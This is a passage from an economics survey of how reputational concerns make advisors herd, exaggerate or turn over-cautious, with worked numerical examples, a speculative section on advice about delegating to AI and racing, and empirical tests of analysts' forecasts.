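Holmström's result that managers prefer to propose nothing also fails to hold when managers know their own ability. *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* considers an agent who knows her ability and chooses between a risky project and a safe one. If success is a clear enough sign of high ability, choosing the risky project raises her reputation even if the project fails. She therefore takes too many risks, whatever her ability.

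### When being right in company is worth little

An advisor can also gain from disagreeing without knowing anything about its own ability, if good advisors are worth more when they are scarce. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, start from models in which a second expert copies the first, but assume that an expert is most valuable as the only smart one, since a client who already has one good advisor may not need another. If the extra value of being the only smart expert is large enough, the second expert always opposes the first. Otherwise, the second may still herd.

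Ben needs a larger premium to dissent when the question is more settled. In the earlier case, where he doesn't know his ability and gets a bad signal after Anna's "invest", an even starting belief left him indifferent between agreeing and dissenting, so any premium makes him dissent. With a starting belief of 60 per cent, being the only smart advisor must be worth about 4.6 times as much as being one of two before he dissents. If clients have a modest preference for originality, advisors would therefore dissent mainly on open questions.

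An expert may also dissent to damage a rival. In Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2025), *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, two experts speak at the same time, each knowing her own ability, and one starts with a better reputation. Wise experts always see the truth, while ordinary ones have noisy signals and care how they compare with the other expert. Suppose the evaluator thinks the stronger expert has an 80 per cent chance of being wise and the weaker one 30 per cent. Ordinary signals are right 60 per cent of the time, and the evaluator never learns the truth. If the evaluator assumes that both experts report their signals honestly, agreement moves their reputations to 84 and 40 per cent. Disagreement moves them to 71 and 8 per cent, because it shows that at least one expert is ordinary, and that is more likely to be the weaker one.

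A stronger expert who knows she is ordinary can therefore protect her lead by reporting the opposite of her signal, unlike the other advisors in this section, who overstate what they believe. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez find that this requires the experts' reputations to differ and the evaluator to often fail to learn the truth. If their reputations are equal, or if they don't compare themselves with each other, full honesty is always an equilibrium.

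### Decision makers who contradict good advice

The person who receives advice may also have a reputation to protect. Voters or shareholders judge the decisions that a minister or chief executive makes on advice. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, finds that decision makers with career concerns contradict public information too often, whether it is the prior or somebody's recommendation, and that some refuse to consult anybody even though advice is free. Able decision makers need advice less, so going without it can make a decision maker look able.

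In Levy's model, even advisors who care only about getting the right outcome bias their recommendations, because they expect the decision maker to contradict them too readily. An observer who saw only the advice might blame the advisor's ambition for a distortion that starts with the decision maker. *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns* (Levy, 2000), an earlier version of the work, obtained these results without assuming any tournament or competition.

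Winner-take-all contests produce bold forecasts for a different reason. The prize goes to whoever comes closest, so nobody has to infer anything about ability. Moving a forecast slightly from the honest one, away from the prior, barely lowers the chance of being exactly right but immediately reduces the number of rivals who would share the prize. If the economists' evidence and the prior are equally precise, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula puts a weight of 0.62 on the evidence, compared with 0.50 in an honest forecast. A forecaster with evidence of 4 and a prior of 2 therefore announces 3.24 instead of 3, even if she has no idea how good she is. A client who knows the rules of the contest can work backwards from 3.24 to the evidence, which is impossible when reputation has made advice coarse.

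### When the client can also see an AI's answer

A client can ask an AI system the same question and use its answer as a consensus to compare with an expert's advice. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker who makes a forecast after seeing an algorithm's. The worker knows whether he is skilled. His manager doesn't, but sees both forecasts and later the outcome. A skilled worker is more accurate than the algorithm and an unskilled one is less accurate, so the firm would like unskilled workers to repeat the algorithm's forecast.

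In Weitzner's model, unskilled workers cannot be relied on to follow the algorithm when it disagrees with them. If only skilled workers overrode it, doing so would prove skill, and every worker would do it. In the only informative equilibrium, skilled workers always report their own view, and unskilled workers sometimes report theirs when the algorithm disagrees. Without an algorithm, both kinds would report honestly, because Weitzner assumes that the two possible outcomes start out equally likely.

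In Weitzner's example, unskilled workers are right 55 per cent of the time, the algorithm 60 per cent and skilled workers 62 per cent. When an unskilled worker and the algorithm disagree, the worker defers only 1.5 per cent of the time. The forecasts that reach the manager are right 58.5 per cent of the time on average, less than a twentieth of a percentage point more often than without the algorithm. The firm would reach 60 per cent by using the algorithm alone, and 61 per cent if unskilled workers always deferred to it.

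Workers defer more to a better algorithm, since overriding it is more likely to end in a visible mistake. Suppose the algorithm is right 80 per cent of the time and skilled workers 90 per cent, while unskilled workers stay at 55. Unskilled workers then defer a little more than half the time. Even so, the resulting forecasts are right 79 per cent of the time, slightly worse than the algorithm alone and well short of the 85 per cent the firm could have had.

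As evidence, Weitzner cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. He also cites Shaffer and colleagues, who found that patients think less of doctors who use computerised recommendations. The second finding bears more directly on reputation. Weitzner acknowledges that the judges may have been wrong about when they knew better, and people also resist algorithms when nobody is evaluating them.

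The argument also assumes that evaluators believe some experts can still beat the machine. If they stop believing this, overriding the machine no longer suggests skill, and experts lose this motive for doing it. They might then do better to defer, or to look for questions where human knowledge still matters. The motive to override should therefore be strongest in fields where the best practitioners still outperform AI but ordinary ones now do worse than it.

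*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes another reason to shift advice away from an AI's answer. The advisor wants the client's final decision to match a target, which may be the truth. The advisor can predict the answer the client's AI assistant would give, but not whether the client will ask it. The client averages her own initial estimate with whatever advice she gets, and does not suspect that the advisor is being strategic.

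Suppose the client's initial estimate of 10 is correct, but her AI assistant will say 14. She trusts the advisor as much as herself and the AI twice as much. If there is an even chance she will consult the AI, the advisor should say 8.4 according to Liu and Sinchaisri's formula. She then settles on 9.2 without the AI and 11.6 with it. If she were certain to consult it, the advisor should say 2, which would bring her to exactly 10.

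The correction grows as consultation becomes more likely. It first rises and then falls as the client's trust in the AI grows, because an AI she hardly trusts needs little correcting, and one she trusts almost completely leaves the advisor with little influence. Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online forecasting game with 69 people. A crude version of the correction reduced the average error of final forecasts compared with unadjusted advice, but did not eliminate the error.

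This advisor wants influence, and would give the same advice if nobody ever judged its ability. Concern for its reputation may even restrain it, since an evaluator who later compares the advice with the truth will see that the advisor said 8.4, or even 2, when the answer was 10. Yet its advice looks much like that of an unskilled worker trying to seem smarter than the algorithm. Telling the two apart would require separately varying whether the client can see the AI's answer and whether the evaluator can.

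### Where to expect a pull to disagree

The strongest sign that disagreeing pays is that an advisor knows much more about its own ability than its evaluators do, as when a specialist moves to a new employer after a long career. An established reputation may have a similar effect. In *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, decision makers with a high reputation are less likely to herd, because their reputation gives them confidence in their own signals and protects them if things go badly. Advisors also have more reason to disagree when they are rewarded for being the only one who was right, or when evaluators can compare their advice with a published consensus or an AI's answer.

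The effect is less clear when evaluators seldom learn the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspapers leaned towards their readers, while Prendergast and Stole's young managers leaned away from the prior. In both models, the advisor tries to depart from expectations about as far, or as often, as an able one would. For example, a newspaper's signals might be right 60 per cent of the time, while its readers are 75 per cent sure that a war is going well. Even after a bad signal, the newspaper should put the chance that the war is going well at 67 per cent, so if it printed its best guess, it would never print bad news. But a perfectly informed newspaper would print bad news a quarter of the time, so this one does too. It therefore hides some of its bad signals, but still contradicts its readers more often than its own judgement warrants.

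When there is a firm consensus, reputational incentives can lead advisors to agree or to disagree, depending on whether they know their own ability. In the earlier example, everyone was 90 per cent sure that the answer was yes, and an advisor who didn't know its own ability said yes even though its signal pointed to no. If advisors know their ability and nothing else changes, an able advisor with the same signal still thinks yes is 69 per cent likely. But once evaluators expect able advisors to dissent, its expected reputation is 0.55 if it says no and 0.42 if it says yes, so it says no. Advisors who know they have no ability say no about a quarter of the time, so as to look able. Overall, a quarter of the advice contradicts the consensus, and four-fifths of that dissent is wrong.

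## When it pays an advisor to recommend the safe option

Anna and Ben's evaluators learned how the investment turned out even if the client didn't invest, as anyone can with a listed share. This isn't possible with many projects. If a company never launches a product, nobody finds out how it would have sold, so nobody can show that the advisor who opposed it was wrong. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, by Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, analyzes how this affects an advisor who fully shares the company's goals but also cares about looking competent.

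### A failure with a name attached

Suppose Clara advises a company on whether to launch projects, and the company always follows her advice. Half of all projects are good. Half of all advisors are able, and nobody, including Clara, knows whether she is one of them. For each project she receives a signal x between 0 and 1, and high values favour a launch. The signal's probability density is 1 + a(2x − 1) if the project is good and 1 − a(2x − 1) if it is bad, where the strength a is 0.8 for an able advisor and 0.2 for a less able one. An able advisor's signal therefore falls on the correct side of 0.5 70 per cent of the time, and a less able one's 55 per cent. Since Clara is equally likely to have either strength, she puts the probability that a project is good at 0.25 + 0.5x.

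A success earns the company as much as a failure costs it, so Clara should recommend a launch whenever her confidence exceeds 50 per cent. If evaluators expect her to do so, they also expect 70 per cent of an able advisor's launches to succeed and 55 per cent of a less able advisor's. Her reputation then moves as follows:

- after a success, 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.55) = 0.56;
- after a failure, 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45) = 0.40;
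- after advice not to launch, it stays at 0.50, because both kinds of advisor give that advice half the time.

If Clara is exactly 50 per cent confident, her expected reputation is 0.50 if she advises against the launch and 0.48 if she recommends it. In general, recommending the launch lowers her expected reputation by ρ(1 − ρ)(h − l)bz(1 − z) / (1 − b²z²), where ρ is her reputation, h and l are the two signal strengths, b is their average weighted by reputation, and z is the signal at which she starts to recommend launches. In Clara's case, ρ, b and z are all 0.5, and the loss is 0.02.

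Recommending launches doesn't lower the advisor's reputation on average. The launches she recommends succeed 62.5 per cent of the time, and her reputation is 0.56 after a success and 0.40 after a failure, so its average is 0.625 × 0.56 + 0.375 × 0.40 = 0.50. But evaluators can't see how confident she was, so they judge a borderline project by the same standard as all her other launches, as the employers in Holmström's model do.

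How much this matters depends on what else Clara cares about. In the numerical example in *Paying for Failure*, she also has a modest personal stake in each project, and her bar rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent. She then blocks a tenth of the launches she should recommend, but they are the least valuable ones, so the company loses only about 1 per cent of what her advice could have earned it. If her stake were a quarter as large, her bar would be 59 per cent, she would block more than a third of the worthwhile launches, and the company would lose about 13 per cent. With no stake, she would never recommend a launch.

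### Caution and honesty

A client who hears "don't launch" cannot tell whether Clara doubts the project or fears for her reputation. Honest caution depends on the stakes, which is why Anna and Ben's client needed two-thirds confidence, whereas reputational conservatism depends on what evaluators can see. Suppose a rival launched the same product every time Clara's company passed it up. Evaluators could then also see whether she was right to advise against launching, and at 50 per cent confidence either recommendation would give her 0.48. Her extra caution would disappear, even though the project would be just as risky.

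The result also depends on people initially thinking the project is as likely to succeed as to fail. If everyone expects only four in ten projects to succeed, able advisors advise against launching more often than less able ones do, so refusing is a sign of ability. At 50 per cent confidence, Clara then expects a reputation of 0.51 if she refuses and 0.46 if she recommends. If everyone expects six in ten to succeed, she expects 0.48 if she refuses and 0.49 if she recommends, so taking the risk is slightly better for her reputation. The incentive to agree with general opinion can therefore cancel the incentive to choose the safe option, and advisors should be most over-cautious about projects that people already doubt.

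### Advisors with more to lose

Lukyanov and Vlasova ask whether advisors of higher standing are more cautious. Their expert cares only about her reputation and, if there is one, a bonus for success. Without the bonus, she recommends the risky option if her confidence exceeds F / (S + F), where S is the reputation she gains from a success and F the reputation she loses from a failure. With Clara's figures, the threshold is 0.10 / (0.06 + 0.10), or 62.5 per cent.

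They find that this bar rises with reputation if a better reputation reduces the expected gain from recommending the risk for an expert at the bar. Their appendix derives this condition from normally distributed signals, but the derivation wrongly assumes that the higher an advisor's reputation is before a failure, the lower it is afterwards. By Bayes' rule, a higher reputation before a failure means a higher one afterwards. A simpler calculation still gives a reason to expect the condition to hold. If able advisors' launches succeed 70 per cent of the time and other advisors' launches 55 per cent, whatever their reputation, the bar equals the success rate that evaluators expect from the advisor. That rate is 62.5 per cent for an advisor with a reputation of 0.50 and 68.5 per cent for one with 0.90. Because evaluators expect an admired advisor to succeed, a success impresses them less and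 a failure surprises them more. Senior advisors should therefore propose risks less often than juniors and succeed more often when they do.

Lukyanov and Vlasova also suggest that senior advisors are more cautious because clients follow their advice more often, which exposes more of their failures. But in the paper's formula, being followed more often doesn't make an advisor more cautious, because it increases the possible gain and the possible loss by the same proportion.

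The relationship between reputation and caution can reverse. Lukyanov and Vlasova construct a case in which success brings larger rewards to advisors with higher reputations, and the most admired advisors take the most risk. A stake in the result can have the same effect, because evaluators who are nearly sure of an advisor barely react to one more outcome. If Clara's reputation were 0.95, she would lose only 0.006 by recommending a launch at 50 per cent confidence, and with the original stake she would need about 51 per cent confidence to recommend it, instead of 52.5. So an eminent advisor who cares only about reputation should be more cautious than a junior, but one who also cares about results may be less cautious.

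### When taking the risk looks able

Chen's *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* compares managers who know their own ability with managers who, like Clara, don't. A manager who doesn't know her ability is too cautious unless the project's quality can be verified, in which case she reveals it and the right projects go ahead. A manager who knows her ability takes too many risks even when the quality can be verified.

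Chen's manager carries out the project herself, as do the lawyers and surgeons among the examples, so talent raises the chance of success and the safe choice is a sign of weakness. When an advisor only predicts a project's outcome, the reversal depends on the honest bar, as it does in Clara's example. Suppose advisors know their own ability and the bar is 60 per cent because failures are expensive. A less able advisor's confidence never exceeds 60 per cent, so among honest advisors only able ones recommend launches. Recommending a launch would then prove ability even if the launch failed, while advising against one would lower a reputation from 0.50 to 0.38. Less able advisors would therefore start recommending bad projects.

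If failures do little harm and a project needs only a 40 per cent chance of success to be worth recommending, honest but less able advisors recommend every project, so refusing one proves ability. If a project needs a 50 per cent chance, able and less able advisors each recommend half of all projects, and Clara's original caution remains.

### Correct advice that looks biased

An advisor may also want to look unbiased. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) considers an advisor who shares the client's goals, but the client can't rule out that she always favours one option. One example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. A racist would also oppose it, so honest advice would make her look racist. She cares about looking racist only because she wants policy makers to listen to her on other questions later.

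Suppose the client thinks the advisor is equally likely to be good or biased, and that a biased advisor always recommends the suspect option. A good advisor reports her signal, which is right three-quarters of the time. If the advisor recommends the suspect option, her reputation for being unbiased (the probability that she is good) falls even if she turns out to be right, from 0.50 to 0.75 / (0.75 + 1), or about 0.43. If she turns out to be wrong, it falls to 0.20. If she recommends the other option, it rises to 1 whether or not she is right.

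Good advisors may still stay honest, because a lie damages the decision at hand. If the biased advisor gives equal weight to the present decision and a later one, Morris's formulas imply that the good advisor is fully honest until the later decision matters to her about twelve times as much as the present one. That ratio is high for a single later decision, but less so if the later decision stands for the rest of a career in public debate. If the later decision matters enough, good advisors avoid the suspect option so often that biased advisors lose their reason to recommend it. The advice then conveys no information, and the client ignores it.

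Concern about looking biased also has benefits, because it makes biased advisors moderate their advice and helps the client learn whom to trust. The good advisor's problem disappears if biased advisors want the opposite of whatever the client wants, and can disappear if they are equally likely to lean either way. Morris also assumes that the advisor cannot prove what she saw. Orzach, in *Self Censorship of Hard Information*, asks whether people would withhold even verifiable evidence, since sharing it can make others wonder what kind of person would bring it up. According to *Good Lies* (2019), withholding advice to look unbiased also makes advisors' ability harder to judge, because their mistakes are weaker evidence of ability when they don't report what they believe.

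Ely and Välimäki (2003) show in *Bad Reputation* that the desire to look unbiased can make advice worthless. In their example, as presented by Wolitzky (2024) in *Reputation in Markets*, each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, and a bad one always replaces the engine. Each motorist comes once and sees which repairs earlier customers had, but not whether those customers needed them.

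Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist, the wrong one costs 2, and one mechanic in a hundred is bad. If good mechanics are honest, each new engine doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. After seven in a row, a motorist would still hire a mechanic who would be honest if good, but after eight would not. A good mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row, and then sees a car that needs an eighth, can therefore keep getting customers only by doing a useless tune-up. Motorists foresee this and stay away after seven engines. The same reasoning then keeps them away after six, then five, and so on back to the first customer.

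If the mechanic is patient enough, and motorists would always hire a mechanic they knew to be good, nobody ever hires the mechanic. Without the second assumption, motorists sometimes hire the mechanic, but a good mechanic's average gain still shrinks towards zero as patience increases. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, find that the problem persists if motorists get imperfect information about whether past repairs were right. Adding mechanics who are always honest helps only if there are enough of them. Ely and Välimäki show that mechanics and customers can avoid these losses when both have long-run objectives, as a taxi firm that keeps returning to the same garage might.

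An advisor protects a reputation for being unbiased by recommending the option a biased advisor would avoid, which may be the riskier one. For the mechanic, that means recommending a tune-up for a car with a failing engine.

### Which advice about AI leaves no record

None of these models deals with AI, so applying them to advice on delegation or racing yields hypotheses, not findings. In *Paying for Failure*, the distortion comes entirely from what evaluators can observe, and the advisor needs no bias or dislike of risk. The safe option for an advisor is therefore whichever one evaluators cannot later hold against it, even if that option is dangerous for the client. The likely records look roughly like this:

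| Advice | What evaluators would see if it were wrong | When |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate a task whose results people check | Errors in that task | Soon |
| Delegate many decisions, a few at a time | A gradual loss of control with many causes | Late, if at all |
| Hold back from delegating | Competitors that delegated pulling ahead | Fairly soon |
| Race a rival state | An accident or a crisis to which many parties contributed | Late, perhaps too late to judge anyone |
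| Hold back from racing | The rival taking the lead | Within a few years |

Delegating a single task to an AI system is like Clara's launch if people check the system's work. A hospital that lets an AI system read scans may hear about the tumours the system misses, but a hospital that doesn't will not hear about the tumours it would have caught. An advisor who wants to look able would therefore be too cautious about recommending delegation.

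The roles may be reversed for gradual delegation because, according to Kulveit and colleagues, the drawbacks of restraint appear early, while the harm from delegating may stay hidden for years. Endorsing delegation may then leave no record of failure, in which case Clara's arithmetic applies with the two options swapped. An advisor who thinks restraint is equally likely to be right or wrong would expect a reputation of 0.48 from recommending it and 0.50 from endorsing delegation.

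Clara's concern for her reputation can barely restrain her even when evaluators trace some of the harm to her. Suppose they trace only one in ten of her failed launches back to her and mistake the rest for successes. She then loses only about 0.001 in reputation by recommending a launch at 50 per cent confidence, down from 0.02.

Advice on racing may work in a similar way, but the rival's reaction complicates it. If a government speeds up on an advisor's recommendation and its rival then speeds up too, the advice will look correct even if the rival would otherwise have held back.

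These effects are small in Clara's example and would change only close decisions. But delegation may happen through many small decisions, and a slight lean in the same direction each time could add up.

Suspicion of bias could push the other way. If clients suspect that an AI advisor favours AI because its developer profits, then by Morris's argument the advisor would lose trust by endorsing delegation, even when delegation was the right choice, and gain trust by recommending restraint. A human advisor whose job is at risk would be suspected of the opposite bias and might endorse delegation to look disinterested.

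Halac and Kremer (2018), in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, study managers who learn privately that a project is going badly but may delay quitting because quitting would reveal the failure, such as bankers who roll over bad loans. They find that when managers learn from bad news, such as a default, this distortion tends to be larger for projects that people expected to do well. After a client has delegated, an advisor who recommended it would similarly have a reason to advise against reversing the decision, since a reversal would reveal a mistake that nobody else had noticed yet.

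## How to test a record of advice for herding or exaggeration

Concern for reputation can move an advisor towards the consensus or away from it, and theory alone can seldom show which. A record of past advice can help, but it omits the private signals behind the advice and may omit the outcomes too. Most attempts to get round this problem study security analysts, who forecast companies' earnings for brokerage houses and banks, while others study fund managers or economic forecasters. A sound test has three steps: finding out whether advisors suffer for giving bold advice, checking whether the advice itself is distorted, and seeing whether the distortion varies with what the advisor has to gain or lose.

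### Step 1: Find out what happens to bold advisors

To measure the incentive, a researcher follows advisors' careers and compares people who were equally accurate but departed from the consensus by different amounts. If accuracy also differed, the comparison would confuse a penalty for boldness with the penalty for being wrong.

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, compared inexperienced and experienced analysts. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts and, at any given level of accuracy, after bold ones. Analysts' behavior was consistent with these risks. In an earlier version of the article (Kubik, Solomon and Hong, 1999), younger analysts stayed closer to the consensus and tended to publish their forecasts after older analysts did.

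Marcelino's (2015) master's thesis, *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?*, repeated the exercise for about 18,500 analysts of American companies between 1983 and 2013. Marcelino counted an analyst as having lost her job if she stopped supplying forecasts to I/B/E/S, a database that covers most of the profession, and as promoted if she moved from a bank with fewer than 25 analysts to a larger one. About 345 analysts a year dropped out, and only 33 moved up. Bold analysts still dropped out more often than equally accurate conventional ones, but the effect was smaller than in the original study. It weakened further after 2003, by which time American regulators had tightened the rules on analysts' conflicts of interest. Dropping out is a crude measure of job loss, since an analyst also disappears from the database if her bank stops contributing to it.

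The direction of a bold forecast also matters. Hong and Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that accurate analysts were more likely to move to prestigious brokerage houses, but so were analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus, even at the same level of accuracy. When analysts covered shares their employer had underwritten, their careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. Such analysts have reason to forecast above the consensus but not below it.

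*Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1999) gives fuller figures for people who invest money rather than publish forecasts. It covers managers who were running a growth or growth-and-income fund alone in January of 1992, 1993 or 1994, a total of 453 managers and 1,320 manager-years. A manager counted as having lost the job if he had left the fund by the following January without moving to a post where he managed more money. This happened in 15.5 per cent of manager-years. Doing ten percentage points worse than average, after adjusting for risk, raised the chance of losing the job by 7 points for a manager of average age, 44, and by 14 points for one ten years younger.

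Chevalier and Ellison then asked whether an unusual portfolio carried an extra penalty at a given level of return. The table shows how much a portfolio one standard deviation more unusual changed the chance of losing the job, in percentage points:

| Manager and type of boldness | If the fund trailed the market | If it beat the market |
|---|---|---|
| Age 35, unusual choice of industries | +4.5 | +2.0 |
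| Age 35, unusual level of risk | +5.5 | +1.0 |
| Age 45, unusual choice of industries | +2.7 | +0.4 |
| Age 45, unusual level of risk | +2.0 | −2.2 |

Only the three largest figures are statistically distinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, though, the estimates mean that boldness raised a 35-year-old's risk of dismissal even when it succeeded.

Young managers also had reason to avoid risk itself. Among managers under 45, each percentage point further behind the market raised the chance of losing the job by about 1.7 points, while each point further ahead lowered it by only 0.3. A gamble with even odds of beating or trailing the market by five points would therefore have raised a young manager's chance of dismissal by 3.5 points on average. Managers' behaviour fits these incentives. A manager ten years younger than average chose an industry mix about 11 per cent closer to that of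 similar funds, and a risk level about 12 per cent closer.

These penalties may come from customers' resentment of a manager who departs from the fund's style, rather than from doubts about the manager's ability. A company that sells a "growth" fund has more or less promised a style of investing. Chevalier and Ellison mention Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. The press criticised him for concentrating on technology shares in 1995, although his fund beat 80 per cent of growth funds that year, and he left in 1996 after moving into cash and bonds. Either explanation gives the manager the same reason to conform, but a client who wants more independent advice needs to know which one applies. The age pattern also disappears in later data, where fund companies watch experienced managers' results more closely than before and inexperienced managers no longer take less risk than experienced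 ones.

In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, Clement and Tse (2005) classify a revised forecast as bold if it is above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and as herding otherwise. For example, if an analyst has forecast earnings of 100 cents a share and the consensus is 110, a revision to 115 is bold and one to 108 is herding. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a larger brokerage, and less likely if they covered many industries. Bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones.

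This can be consistent with the finding that analysts lose their jobs for being bold. Able analysts may be bold because they have good evidence, while employers still punish boldness in newcomers whose evidence they don't trust. The label also doesn't show whether anyone was dishonest, since either of the two revisions in the example could be the analyst's best estimate.

### Step 2: Check the advice against the outcome

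Forecasts that lie close together don't prove herding, because honest forecasters with poor private evidence also make similar forecasts. Suppose a panel of economists starts from public data that point to growth of 2 per cent, and each also has private evidence a third as precise as the public data. An honest economist then moves a quarter of the way from 2 towards her own evidence. If the errors in the private evidence have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the honest forecasts have a spread of a quarter of a point. If the economists herd and move only half as far as they should, the spread falls to an eighth of a point. But the spread would also be about an eighth of a point if the economists were honest and their private evidence were about a sixth as precise as in the first case.

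Shared mistakes don't prove herding any more than shared opinions do. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008) point out in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets* that analysts can all be badly wrong in hindsight even if markets use all available information efficiently.

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, look instead at which side of each forecast the outcome falls on. Suppose the consensus is 2 per cent and an economist's evidence justifies 3. If she reports 3, growth is as likely to turn out above her forecast as below it. If she herds and reports 2.5, growth will probably be higher than she said. If she exaggerates and reports 3.5, it will probably be lower. An honest forecast therefore overshoots half the time, where overshooting means that it lies further from the consensus than the outcome does, or that the outcome falls on the other side of the consensus altogether.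 The test averages the overshooting rates on the two sides:

S = ½ × [P(forecast > outcome, given forecast > consensus) + P(forecast < outcome, given forecast < consensus)].

An honest advisor has an S of 0.5. A lower S indicates herding, and a higher S indicates exaggeration. In the two-panel example, the two groups' forecasts are equally close together, but the honest economists with poor evidence would overshoot 50 per cent of the time and the herders with better evidence 41 per cent.

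Suppose an analyst, Dora, has forecast the earnings per share of ten companies, in cents. The consensus for each company is the average of other analysts' forecasts just before she published hers.

| Company | Consensus | Dora's forecast | Result | Did she overshoot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 104 | Yes |
| 2 | 50 | 56 | 58 | No |
| 3 | 80 | 90 | 83 | Yes |
| 4 | 120 | 127 | 125 | Yes |
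| 5 | 40 | 46 | 38 | Yes |
| 6 | 90 | 80 | 86 | Yes |
| 7 | 60 | 54 | 50 | No |
| 8 | 70 | 62 | 67 | Yes |
| 9 | 110 | 100 | 98 | No |
| 10 | 30 | 25 | 29 | Yes |

Dora overshot on four of the five companies where she was above the consensus and on three of the five where she was below it. Her S is ½ × (0.8 + 0.6), or 0.7, which points to exaggeration. But ten forecasts are too few to establish it, because an honest analyst would overshoot on at least seven of ten about 17 per cent of the time. If Dora's true rate of overshooting were 60 per cent, a researcher would need about 200 independent forecasts for a four-in-five chance of detecting the exaggeration at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

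Averaging the two sides protects the test against surprises that affect every company. Suppose an unexpected boom had added 3 cents to each result. Dora would then have overshot on three of the five high forecasts instead of four, and on four of the five low ones instead of three, so her S would still be 0.7. Averaging also helps if the database records a different measure of earnings from the one analysts forecast, or if all analysts are too optimistic. Shared information doesn't bias the test either, because an honest forecast should overshoot half the time even when many analysts have the same evidence.

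Bernhardt and colleagues found that American analysts exaggerated rather than herded, overshooting the consensus in the direction of their private information. They exaggerated less when they had more information. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues applied the same test in Germany in *Do German security analysts herd?* (2009) and also found exaggeration.

The overshooting test counts misses but ignores their size. In *Measuring Herding and Exaggeration by Equity Analysts and Other Opinion Sellers*, Zitzewitz measures how much of an analyst's disagreement with the consensus is justified by the outcome, by regressing (outcome − consensus) on (forecast − consensus). An honest forecaster has a slope of 1, because when she forecasts 10 cents above the consensus, the outcome is on average 10 cents above it too. A slope below 1 indicates exaggeration, and one above 1 indicates herding. The herding economists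 above, who moved half as far from the consensus as they should have, would have a slope of 2.

Dora's slope is 0.60, so she exaggerated her differences with the consensus by a factor of about 1.7. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.98, which just excludes 1, the slope expected of an honest forecaster. Measuring the size of the misses extracts more information from ten forecasts than counting the misses does, but it lets one extreme result change the answer. Zitzewitz, like Bernhardt and colleagues, concluded that analysts exaggerate.

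Some advice, such as an analyst's "buy" recommendation, names no figure to compare with the outcome. In *Do Analysts Herd?*, Jegadeesh and Kim therefore used investors' reactions to test for herding. Share prices moved more when an analyst changed a recommendation away from the consensus than when the change brought it closer. They infer that analysts herd and that investors know it, so investors take more notice of an analyst who moves away from the consensus. Analysts herded more if they worked at larger brokerage houses or covered shares on which recommendations already agreed. This evidence is less direct than a comparison with outcomes, because it depends on investors having judged the analysts correctly.

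### Step 3: Compare advisors with different stakes

Even a clear departure from S = 0.5 doesn't show that reputation caused it. An overconfident analyst who never thinks about her career would also overshoot. If reputation is the cause, the distortion should vary with what advisors stand to gain or lose from looking able.

Lamont's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002) compares economic forecasters at different ages. In data from 1971 to 1989, forecasters moved further from the consensus as they became older and more established, and their forecasts became less accurate. If they had moved away because they were growing more skilled, their accuracy should have improved. Lamont concluded that reputation influenced the forecasts, since established forecasters had less to fear from departing from the consensus.

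Another test compares forecasters who work for different kinds of employers. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), Laster, Bennett and Geoum assume that some employers value publicity as well as accuracy. A forecaster gets the most publicity by being right when few others are. Even forecasters with identical information will therefore make different forecasts, and those who gain most from publicity will move furthest from the consensus. Twenty years of American growth forecasts fit this account. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly strayed far from it. The distance varied by industry and was greatest for independent forecasting firms, which need to attract clients.

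Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, compare analysts with themselves over time. Analysts compete for places in an annual "all-star" ranking and for standing within their own firms. Between 1991 and 2007, analysts who were behind partway through a contest were more likely than those ahead to become bolder in the time left. The effect was stronger when less time was left, and among inexperienced analysts. Differences in temperament can't easily explain this, because the same analysts changed as their position changed.

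Graham's *Herding among Investment Newsletters* (1999) tested whether newsletters followed the recommendations of Value Line, a prominent investment adviser. Newsletters were more likely to follow it if their ability was low, but also if their reputation was high, because they then had more to protect. Lamont's established forecasters, by contrast, were bolder. Newsletters also herded more when their private signals were correlated, as Scharfstein and Stein's argument about shared blame predicts.

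The clearest evidence against a reputational explanation comes from Ehrbeck and Waldmann's *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?* (1996), which uses forecasts of interest rates on US Treasury bills. If evaluators judge forecasters by the pattern of their forecasts, a poor forecaster should imitate good ones. For instance, if good forecasters revise their forecasts little, a poor one should revise too little. But Ehrbeck and Waldmann found that forecasts were biased in the directions typical of inaccurate forecasters. This counts against the simple models they tested, and they think errors of judgement such as overconfidence explain the bias better. It doesn't count against every model in which forecasters are strategic. In a contest for publicity, for example, a forecaster may gain from an extreme forecast that nobody mistakes for a sign of accuracy.

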